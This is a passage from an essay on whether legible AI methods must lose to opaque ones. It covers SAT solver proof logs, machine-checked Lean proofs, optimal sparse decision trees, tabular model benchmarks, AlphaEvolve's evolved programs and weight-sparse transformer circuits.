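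Other people in the discussion argued that structure matters too. One pointed out that if researchers found a neural network using a known procedure to reason over a huge table of probabilities, they would consider it great progress, even if they couldn't read the table. People who build a probabilistic model themselves know the procedure from the start. The same is true of MYCIN and XCON, since people wrote the program that applies the rules. Another listed large software systems, such as the Unity game engine and an epidemic simulator, that may be too complex for any one person to understand but are still far more interpretable than learned networks. These examples suggest that a large system can stay fairly readable if its designers divide it into parts that people can understand separately. MYCIN, by contrast, was what Clancey calls "a flat system of rules".

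Another commenter came close to equating hand-coded with legible. He argued that logical models are easier to interpret because nobody trained them, and that a neural network would be interpretable too if a person had chosen each neuron's meaning and set the weights to match. This is partly true. When Clancey's group couldn't tell what a clause was for, they could ask the person who wrote it, which nobody can do with a learned weight. But the explanation was in the author's memory rather than in the rule, so it is lost when the author leaves or forgets. Asking authors is also little help in working out what thousands of rules will do together.

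A system is somewhat easier to understand if a person wrote its rules, but its size seems to matter more. In a small rule system, a doctor can read every rule, work through a case by hand and predict what the program will recommend. The doctor may also notice that a rule is missing, or that one makes an assumption that doesn't hold for a particular patient. A small decision tree learned from patient records has the same advantages, although there is no author to ask why it tests for one symptom and not another.

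## SAT solvers and machine-checked proofs

The expert system XCON became hard to maintain at about 6,000 rules. Programs called SAT solvers handle much larger sets of logical conditions and can record enough of their reasoning for a separate program to verify the answer. They are the best example of search that scales and still leaves a full record.

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether a formula's variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in the formula holds. A clause is a list of alternatives, such as "a or b or not c", and it holds if at least one of them does. With n variables there are 2^n possible assignments, which is too many to try for a large formula. Many practical problems can be translated into SAT, and engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as verifying hardware designs.

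### A solver on eight clauses

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, give a small formula that has no solution:

1. a or b or not c
2. not a or not b or c
3. b or c or not d
4. not b or not c or d
5. a or c or d
6. not a or not c or not d
7. not a or b or d
8. a or not b or not d

A modern solver could deal with it as follows:

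- *Guess.* No clause settles anything yet, so the solver guesses that a is true and then that b is true.
- *Propagate.* With a and b true, clause 2 can hold only if c is true. Clause 4 then requires d to be true.
- *Meet a conflict.* Clause 6 fails, because a, c and d are all true.
- *Learn.* The values of c and d followed from a and b, so a and b cannot both be true. The solver adds this to the formula as a new clause, "not a or not b".
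- *Backtrack.* The solver withdraws its guess about b but keeps its guess about a. The new clause now makes b false, clause 7 makes d true, clause 3 makes c true, and clause 6 fails again. This conflict depends only on the guess about a, so the solver learns "not a".

With a now fixed as false, the solver guesses that b is true. Clause 8 makes d false, clause 5 makes c true, and clause 4 fails, so the solver learns "not b". With a and b false, clause 1 makes c false, clause 5 makes d true, and clause 3 fails. The solver has no guess left to withdraw, so the formula has no solution.

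A person could have tried all sixteen combinations almost as quickly. Learning is more useful for larger formulas. If this formula had a hundred variables, the single clause "not a or not b" would still rule out a quarter of all combinations.

### The proof log

If a solver finds a solution, anyone can check it by putting the values into the formula. If it reports that there is none, a user has more reason to worry, since a bug might have made it skip a case. Solvers therefore write a log, which consists mostly of the clauses they learned. For the formula above, it could have four lines:

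- not a or not b
- not a
- not b
- contradiction

A separate program checks the log without guessing. It takes each line in turn, assumes it is false, and propagates. For the first line, it sets a and b to true, derives c and d as before, and finds that clause 6 fails, so the line must hold. The checker can then use that line when it tests the next one. If propagation produces no conflict, the line fails this test. The standard log format, DRAT, also allows some steps that don't follow from the formula, as long as they cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. For example, if two groups are interchangeable, the solver may put one item into the first group without loss of generality.

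The log doesn't record why the solver guessed a before b, and the checker doesn't need that information. A bad guess wastes time, but it can't make the checker accept a false line.

### Two enormous proofs

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for the answer. Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that the division is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

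Their translation into SAT has one variable for each number, which is true if the number goes into the first group. Each triple needs two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause prevents all three variables from being true and the other prevents all three from being false. After simplification, the formula for 7,825 had 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. One program split it into a million cases by fixing some of the variables, and a clause-learning solver then worked through them. This took 35,000 processor hours, or about two days on 800 cores. The log was almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took another 16,000 processor hours.

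*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a further check, using a program that has itself been formally proved correct. The program verified all million cases and confirmed that together they covered every possibility.

Schur's problem, which dates from the early twentieth century, is similar. The task is to colour the whole numbers from 1 to n so that a, b and a + b never all have the same colour, where a and b may be equal. The Schur number S(k) is the largest n for which this is possible with k colours. The two-colour case is quick to work out. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. That leaves no colour for 5, since 1 + 4 = 5 rules out red and 2 + 3 = 5 rules out blue. So S(2) is 4.

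Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, proved that S(5) is 160. The computation took 14 processor years, or under three days on a large cluster. The proof is two petabytes, about ten times the size of the Pythagorean one in the same format, and converting and checking it took another 36 processor years. During the main phase, the solvers learned 11 trillion clauses, which would take a person about 350,000 years to read nonstop at one clause a second.

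It is hard to say that anyone understands these proofs. Heule and colleagues say that, to a human reader, a solver's proof is "a giant heap of random information", and they ask whether a readable proof of their theorem exists. They did find a partial explanation. If 2520 is in the first group, then every valid division of the numbers up to 7824 puts 5180 and 5865 in the first group, and 625 and 7800 in the second. Each pair forms a triple with 7825, so 7825 can't go in either group. This explanation is short, but the only known answer to why 5180 and 5865 have to be in the first group is the solver's search.

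One test of understanding is whether a proof helps with the next case. The Schur proof does badly on this test, because Heule expects that S(6) may be beyond any computational method. Yet each step in the log is hardly more difficult than the argument for S(2). Like endgame tablebases in chess, the proof can be inspected and checked, but its length makes it opaque.

The weak Schur problem, a variant in which a and b must differ, shows how much smaller a positive answer can be. A conjecture dating from the 1950s put the limit for five colours at 196. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) gives a valid colouring of the numbers up to 207, which a solver found using partial information about the colouring's structure. A reader can confirm that the conjecture is false with only the five lists of numbers and a short program that checks 10,609 sums.

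### Faster computers and better algorithms

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, measured how much solvers owe to hardware and how much to better methods. They ran three older and three newer solvers on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019, with 200 problems and a limit of 15 minutes for each. These are the average numbers of problems solved:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
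|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New algorithms on the old computer did slightly better than old algorithms on the new one. The faster computer let the newer solvers solve 97 more problems, compared with 27 more for the older solvers, even though the newer ones came close to the maximum of 200. Grasp, the oldest solver, solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one. The researchers warn that other problems or solvers might give different results.

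This fits Sutton's view that the methods worth having are those that can use more computation. But people took decades to design these methods. One of their most important ideas was clause learning. Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that represent different periods. On the 2019 computer, a basic solver without clause learning solved 4 problems, and 45 when another program simplified the formulas first. A solver with clause learning solved 98, and 104 with simplification.

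Learned clauses also make up most of the proof log, so a technique that made solvers much stronger also gave them most of a checkable record. This is good evidence against the view that opaque methods beat legible ones, at least if a checkable record is what people want from legibility. It isn't direct evidence about what an opaque rival could do, because the older and newer solvers were all inspectable.

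The two large proofs also needed some knowledge of the particular problem. Heule says that standard solvers were hopeless for Schur number five, so he designed a new rule for splitting it into cases. For the Pythagorean problem, Heule and colleagues first estimated that the work would take 300,000 processor hours. They cut this to 35,000 by hand-tuning what they call the "magic constants" in the splitting rule. They found these values by experiment, and it is hard to see why one of them should be 550.

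That doesn't make the proof less reliable, since the checker never uses the constants. A solver could even take its guesses from a neural network that nobody can interpret, and the log would be just as easy to check.

### Proofs that AI systems write in Lean

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs for mathematics far beyond SAT. They use Lean, a programming language for mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step. The check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, so people can trust the result even if the system's reasoning is completely opaque.

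Some of this work translates existing proofs. In *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to write a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The following month, Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

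The agents had a lot of human understanding to work from. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that their version follows the original proof and that the agents started from a written plan. But the translation exposed mistakes in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, but 34 departures from the published record were more significant. For one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, the team found a problem in a published argument and had to use a different one. Experts had been able to read these articles for decades, so a proof that people can read may still contain errors that only a mechanical check reveals.

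Other Lean proofs establish new results, and one of them is about SAT itself. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains the background. The exponential time hypothesis, which dates from 1999, concerns formulas with three alternatives in each clause. It says that there is some c greater than 0 such that every method of solving them needs about 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted this. For formulas with any fixed number of alternatives per clause, the model's algorithm needs at most about

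2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. Since log log n grows more slowly than √(log n), the exponent eventually drops below cn, however small c is. OpenAI published a paper together with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, and Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards.

### Understanding after the proof

In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls manuscripts like its paper "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. Computational Complexity recommends O'Donnell's version, rather than OpenAI's paper or the Lean code, to anyone who wants to understand the result. A month after the announcement, Cook (2026) reported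 an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. People thus came to understand a proof that an opaque system had found, which nobody has yet managed with the Schur proof.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, also worked out from OpenAI's paper how large a formula has to be before the new algorithm does anything cleverer than try every combination. Neither the paper nor the Lean proof gives this threshold, which is at least 2^131071 variables and clauses for the version that achieves the main bound. No computer could store such a formula, so although the discovery overturns a central assumption of complexity theory, it gives the makers of SAT solvers nothing they can run.

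Researchers already have to decide how much understanding to require. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools let people make progress on important open problems "without the need for the authors to understand the problem". The organizers worry that such authors could not answer basic questions about their own papers. Each author may now submit at most five papers, and each submission needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which a visible human author explains the main ideas (*Author Video Instructions*). Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions, and STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665.

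Under the rules, authors may use any AI system, however opaque, as long as a person can explain the result. This requirement is weaker than requiring the system itself to be legible, and probably much easier to meet.

### What a check covers

A checker can verify only the statement it is given. According to *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024), accepting a solver's proof of a conjecture requires trusting the translation into logic, the program that performs the translation, and the checker. The checker can be formally proved correct, as in the Schur case. But nobody can formally guarantee that the translation expresses what people meant, because their intent isn't a formal object.

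The risk is small for these two problems. The program that produced the Pythagorean formula has 19 lines, and Heule's program for Schur has about a dozen, so a careful reader can compare each with the original question. In more abstract mathematics, the comparison requires an expert. Szeider had to examine OpenAI's Lean statement before he could confirm that it expressed the intended result, with the weaker bound.

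A check can also cover less than readers of the announcement would assume. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. That is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the accepted theorem does not cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many of these spaces.

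Exact statements are often much harder to write outside mathematics. A dozen lines of code can define a valid colouring, but nobody has a comparable definition of good medical advice or a fair decision about a loan. Developers could ask for a proof of some narrower property, for example that a program never prescribes more than a set dose. The value of that proof would depend on how well they chose the property.

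People also learn little about a system by checking one of its results. A SAT solver only searches for solutions, so its users usually need only a verified answer. A language model that writes Lean proofs may also write software, answer medical questions and act on people's behalf. Its developer could have many correct proofs from the model and still not know how it would behave on a task that no program can check.

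## Decision trees and evolved programs

SAT solvers do not favor proofs that people can follow, but some other programs search only among candidates that people can read. The knowledge these programs produce is both discovered and legible, a combination that the contests in chess, Go and speech recognition hardly tested.

### Finding the best small tree

In a decision tree, the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions lead to a leaf, which gives a prediction. A rule list is a chain of rules, each of which either makes a prediction or passes the case on to the next. Programs have learned trees from data since at least 1984, when the statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues published a method called CART. It chooses one question at a time, taking whichever best separates the cases at that point. This greedy approach is fast, but it can miss much better trees.

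Newer solvers compare whole trees. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) gives each tree the score

error + λ · (number of leaves),

where the error is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong. The lowest score wins, so an extra leaf is worth including only if it cuts the error by more than λ.

Suppose a drug works only for patients who carry exactly one of two gene variants, A and B. The data cover 100 patients, 25 with each combination of variants. They also show who is over 50. Guessing that the drug works for the over-50s and nobody else is right for 60 patients, 15 in each group of 25. With λ = 0.02, the scores are:

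| Questions in the tree | Leaves | Patients wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50 | 0.52 |
| Age | 2 | 40 | 0.44 |
| A, then B for carriers of A only | 3 | 25 | 0.31 |
| A, then B for everyone | 4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Age, then A, then B | 8 | 0 | 0.16 |

A greedy program starts with age, because neither variant is useful by itself. Splitting each age group by one variant still doesn't help, so the program either stops with 40 patients misclassified or keeps going and builds a tree twice as large as necessary. The best tree starts with one variant, although that split helps only when followed by a split on the other.

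A solver can prove that a tree is the best without building all the others. Once it has found the tree that scores 0.08, it can ignore every tree with five or more leaves, since their leaf penalty alone is at least 0.10. This method, called branch and bound, resembles the cut-offs in alpha-beta search. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) reduces the work further by optimizing the two sides of a split separately. Solvers can also store their answers and reuse them. Patients with A but not B form the same group whichever question comes first, so the solver needs to solve for that group only once.

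The search still grows quickly with the number of features and levels. According to *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025), an exact search with k yes-or-no features and d levels of questions may have to solve about (2k)^d smaller problems. With 100 features and five levels, that is 320 billion. The paper's algorithm, SPLIT, searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and at first assumes greedy choices further down, where they do less harm. On bicycle rental data, it took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for an exact solver, and its trees were almost as good.

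Faster hardware has helped too. Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who helped develop several solvers for finding small, accurate trees, writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that she can't imagine what else anyone could have done on a 1984 computer, whereas solvers now find such trees in seconds or minutes. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) reports that a graphics processor made a related tree search more than 23 times faster on one credit dataset. But continuous measurements, such as blood pressure, allow a great many possible questions, and Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen say in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) that a recent exact method for such data is practical only to a depth of three or four.

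Babbar and colleagues cite studies in which greedy trees were on average one or two percentage points less accurate than optimal ones, and ten points less accurate on some datasets. They also cite evidence that people understand trees with fewer leaves better. The extra computation made the trees more accurate without making them any harder to read, so a legibility constraint doesn't stop a method from using more computation. It may limit how much the computation can achieve, however, because once a solver has found the best tree of a given size, a faster computer can't improve on it.

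### Rudin's claim and the Rashomon set

In a 2001 paper, Breiman argued that accurate prediction generally requires complicated models. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin replies that he was grading CART, which is only one way of building a tree. She claims that very sparse models predict about as well as complicated black boxes on most tabular data with noisy outcomes.

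When she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. She also cites Bruce Hoadley, who commented on Breiman's paper and had worked on credit scoring at Fair, Isaac. On one dataset, his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Such models include generalized additive models, which use a separate curve for each column of a table and add up the results. For example, the curve for age in a model of reoffending can fall and then level off, which a straight line can't do.

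Her theoretical argument uses what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Many different models often predict almost equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model f whose loss L(f), such as the tree score above, is within a small margin ε of the best:

L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε.

Rashomon sets can be large. With a margin of 0.01, Babbar and colleagues' program produced 542 trees for a dataset on home-equity loans, and 528 of them were in the true Rashomon set.

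*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why noisy data should lead to large Rashomon sets. Suppose two patients have identical records, but only one recovers. No model can predict both outcomes correctly. A very flexible model fits noise in its training data and does worse on new patients, so analysts move to a simpler class of models. In that class, a larger share of the models, called the Rashomon ratio, perform close to the best.

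The last step is geometrical. If the set is large, it probably contains neighbourhoods of similar models, and some of these should include a simple one. For example, a smooth curve that runs close to a wiggly one gives nearly the same predictions, and on noisy data it may be impossible to tell which is better.

This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Rudin herself states the condition that the simpler class of models must be able to represent the more complex one well enough. Whether small trees or additive curves can do this for a particular table is more or less the point in dispute, so a test is still needed.

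### Images and language

Rudin accepts that enormous neural networks dominate computer vision and language. She attributes this to the lack of noise in those domains. If a picture contains a chair, it always contains a chair, so a model that captures more of the pattern can keep getting more accurate.

Sutton's examples all seem to be the low-noise kind of problem in her distinction. A chess position has a definite result under perfect play, and a clear recording usually has one correct transcript. Her claim could therefore be true of every noisy tabular dataset without contradicting the history he describes, but it offers little to someone who wants a readable language model.

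Trees are also limited by the features they are given. As *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out, each split in a tree tests a single feature. In a medical table, that feature might be blood pressure, which is informative by itself. In an image, it would be the brightness of one pixel, which is almost no help in telling whether the image contains a chair. A tree could test for legs and seats if someone supplied them as columns, but in Sutton's account of computer vision, hand-made features like these lost out. Even in medicine, the solver finds the tree but people choose the features, since someone had to decide that blood pressure was worth recording.

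### Readable models on recent benchmarks

The main opaque models for tabular data used to be boosted trees. Programs such as LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost build many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and add up their outputs. A person can read any single tree but not the combined model. More recently, developers have built networks such as TabPFN, a transformer trained on huge numbers of artificial tables. It takes the rows of a new table that have known outcomes and predicts the outcomes of the others without further training.

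The strongest readable competitor is usually the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model that can also include terms for pairs of columns. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compares the EBM with boosted trees and more compact models on 24 real datasets. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The models' parts are leaves in boosted trees, table entries in the EBM, and mainly rules or patterns in the compact models.

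| Model | Average AUC | Average number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit (a weighted list of rules) | 0.9003 | 133 |
| IAIML-R (Krishnamoorthy's own model) | 0.9002 | 140 |

The EBM lost almost no AUC, but it had more than 2,000 entries. A person can look at its curves one at a time, so in Lipton's terms it is decomposable, though hardly simulatable. The compact models lost a little under one percentage point of AUC, and even their 130 or so parts would take some time to read.

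The EBM does worse on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (*TabArena*, 2025) chose from 1,053 candidates. The benchmark uses Elo ratings, treating each dataset as a game between the methods. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the ratings from October 2026. The last column gives each method's average gap to the best method on each dataset.

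| Method | Elo | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1859 | 8% |
| LightGBM | 1411 | 17% |
| CatBoost | 1400 | 17% |
| EBM | 1254 | 21% |
| Linear model | 988 | 34% |

On these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and TabPFN-3.5 should beat the EBM on about 97%. Elo doesn't measure the size of a win, which helps explain why the EBM looks so much weaker here than in Krishnamoorthy's averages. LightGBM's lead over the EBM also varies by task, rising to 365 points on the 13 datasets that require predicting a quantity rather than a category.

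In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems and could not do so. TabPFN's results make that hard to defend as a general rule. Loan defaults are very noisy, yet *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost across 49 datasets.

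Her claim still holds for some noisy problems. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested models on health-survey data. The EBM scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and TabICL, another pretrained network, 0.8440. The EBM took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor. A hospital would have little reason to choose TabICL here, even if it didn't care about legibility.

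Such comparisons come closer than most to isolating the effect of legibility, because all the models learn from the same columns and nobody writes their rules by hand. However, TabPFN also benefits from training on artificial tables, which the EBM never had, so the EBM's readability doesn't explain all of TabPFN's lead. Human design also matters a great deal to these networks. Cheng and colleagues added 228 Elo points to a similar network's rating for predicting quantities just by improving the program that generates its artificial tables.

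Readable models may also have room to improve. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes additive models in which the curve for one column can depend on a few simple conditions in others. In classification, this closed a median of 31% of the gap between basic additive models and XGBoost. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, so a developer who wants a readable model may have to try several. Methods designed to produce sparse models also took significantly longer to train.

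### How a language model evolves a program

A small tree can express only fairly simple rules, whereas computer code can express any procedure, and people can read it if it is short and clear. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, and its 2025 successor AlphaEvolve use language models to search for programs.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's basic loop:

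1. *Select.* Take some of the better-scoring programs found so far.
2. *Propose.* Show them to a language model, which writes a modified version.
3. *Score.* Run the new program and measure how well it does.
4. *Keep.* Add it to the collection if its score is good enough, and repeat.

The collection needs some variety, or the search may get stuck on minor variations of one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system can balance scores against other traits, such as a program's length and complexity.

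People supply the goal, the starting code and the scoring function, which AlphaEvolve can't change. This can be a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out how to pose their problems so that the system could find valid solutions, which means they used their knowledge to define the problems rather than to solve them.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. There are 6,561 lists of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three lists form a line if, at every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of these lists that contains no line, and the problem is to make it as large as possible. The largest previously known cap set had 496 lists, and FunSearch found one with 512.

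FunSearch evolved a short function that gives every list a priority, rather than evolving the set directly. A fixed program then went through the lists in order of priority and added each one to the set unless it completed a line. The developers could therefore read how the set was built as well as check that it was valid.

Being able to read the code helped the search in a related problem with twelve positions. The developers noticed that the evolved function treated the positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the entries within a group made no difference. They restricted the search to solutions with this symmetry. It then found better ones, which raised the known lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The gain is small, but it came from people understanding the evolved function.

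AlphaEvolve also wrote a short rule that Google uses to assign jobs to machines in its data centres. Google says the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing resources. The company chose the rule over a system trained with deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to understand and debug. Both were discovered by machine, so the comparison comes close to separating legibility from hand-coding.

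### What is readable in an evolved program

The language model that proposes the changes is as opaque as any other, so a user can read its proposals but cannot see how it arrived at them. If the system saves the search record, the user can also inspect the candidate programs, their scores and the versions they came from. This record shows when a line of code appeared and whether the score improved, but not why the model proposed the line.

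Only the finished program runs in the data centre. If people can follow it, the opacity of the model that wrote it matters much less, just as people can check a SAT solver's proof without knowing how the solver made its guesses. But a good score is weaker evidence than a proof, because a scheduling rule that did well on last month's jobs might do badly on next month's. Engineers are more likely to anticipate this if they understand the rule.

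The finished product isn't always readable either. *ResearchEVO* (2026) argues that AlphaEvolve's most celebrated result is a set of numerical coefficients that no human can explain. The result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first such improvement on Strassen's algorithm in 56 years. Anyone can verify the method by working through the algebra, but the criticism still seems fair. *ResearchEVO* also calls the data-centre improvements black boxes, which is harder to accept for the scheduling rule, given Google's reasons for choosing it. The paper describes a rival system, so it has an interest in the comparison.

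AlphaEvolve often evolves programs that search for solutions. Each program gets a fixed amount of time to search, and its score depends on the best solution it finds. A person might understand the program and still not know why the solution it found works.

### Whether evolved code stays readable

The search rewards a high score, so nothing keeps the code short unless the developers add a limit. van Stein and Kotthoff (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, found that language models tend to write more complex code with repeated prompting, and that the added complexity sometimes made the programs perform worse. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) used a language model to improve part of an algorithm that searches for formulas, and found that the code became bloated and progress could stall. Limiting the bloat made the code easier to read and improved the search.

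So at least some of the growth in these two studies was unnecessary for better performance. There is also some evidence that growth isn't inevitable. *Combinatorial Optimization for All* (2025) used several language models to rewrite ten standard algorithms, and the new versions clearly outperformed nine of the originals. Complexity, measured as the number of independent paths through each program, averaged between 5.6 and 7.5 for every model. That is low by the usual standards, and some of the faster versions were simpler than the originals. However, the simplest code, from Claude, lost some performance. These were also rewrites of existing algorithms, so they provide little evidence about what happens after thousands of rounds of evolution.

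Developers can also keep a range of programs and decide afterwards how much complexity to accept. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. The researchers wanted to understand the players, so they examined the simplest programs that fitted the data well rather than the ones that fitted best. A company that earns more from every extra point of accuracy might accept more complexity.

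## Language models trained to be legible

Rudin argues for readable models mainly for noisy tabular data and accepts that enormous neural networks dominate in language. Two groups have since trained language models under a legibility constraint and measured its drawbacks. OpenAI researchers forced most of a network's weights to zero. The company Guide Labs made a network pass its predictions through a layer of named concepts.

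### Forcing weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron is connected to nearly everything in the neighbouring layers, and it often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation, superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping groups of neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent superposition by giving each neuron only a few connections.

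The models start training with all their weights. After each step, the training program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer and fewer over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero in the sparsest models. Nobody specifies which connections to keep or what any neuron should represent.

The models are small and learned only to write Python code. To measure how readable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the correct quotation mark, single or double. Another is to close a list with the correct number of brackets, one or two.

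For each task, a program searches for the smallest part of the network that can do the task alone, which the researchers call a circuit. The program switches off neurons and the channels between them by freezing each at its average activity. What remains must still meet a fixed standard, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The researchers then count the connections in the circuit. When they switched off only the circuit, the model became much worse at the task.

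### A circuit for closing strings

A Python string can open with either kind of quotation mark but has to close with the same kind. The sparse model's circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
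2. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information from one position in the text to another, finds the place where the first neuron was active. It copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the text.
3. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

A person can work through this in their head, so for this one task the model meets Lipton's strictest standard, simulatability. However, the circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections its main components have to the rest of the network. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes.

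The circuit for lists is a better test of whether people understand the model. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far, so a list inside another list gives a higher average. A second attention head then checks whether the average is high enough to call for two closing brackets. Anyone who knows this can predict that the model will close a very long nested list with one bracket when it needs two, because the length dilutes the average. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also caused the sparse model to make an error by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list.

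Predicting errors is much of what people want from legibility. But Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The components of the list circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some parts left out of the description have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without a specific task to start from.

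### What sparse weights cost

Averaged over the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable ability.

This is close to a separating case, because both kinds of model learned what they know from data and the researchers added no knowledge of Python to either. The main difference is the constraint, and the opaque models won by a huge margin. This result supports more directly than any of the earlier contests the idea that legible designs lose because of the constraint itself, wherever their knowledge comes from.

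However, this result measures the penalty for only one constraint, sparse weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists sparse weights as one of five ways to make a network interpretable by design. One of the other four might carry a smaller penalty.

The trade-off between legibility and capability also depends on scale, and it is better in larger networks. If a network's size is fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes it more legible but less capable. If the number of nonzero weights is fixed instead, widening the network improves both, because the same number of connections can be arranged in more ways. Longer training did not have this effect, since it improved the model's predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

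So the method can use some kinds of extra computation to make models more legible, but so far only small ones. Gao and colleagues say that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge, and today's large language models have billions. They also expect complex behaviour in more capable models to produce extremely large circuits, which people might need other AI systems to interpret.

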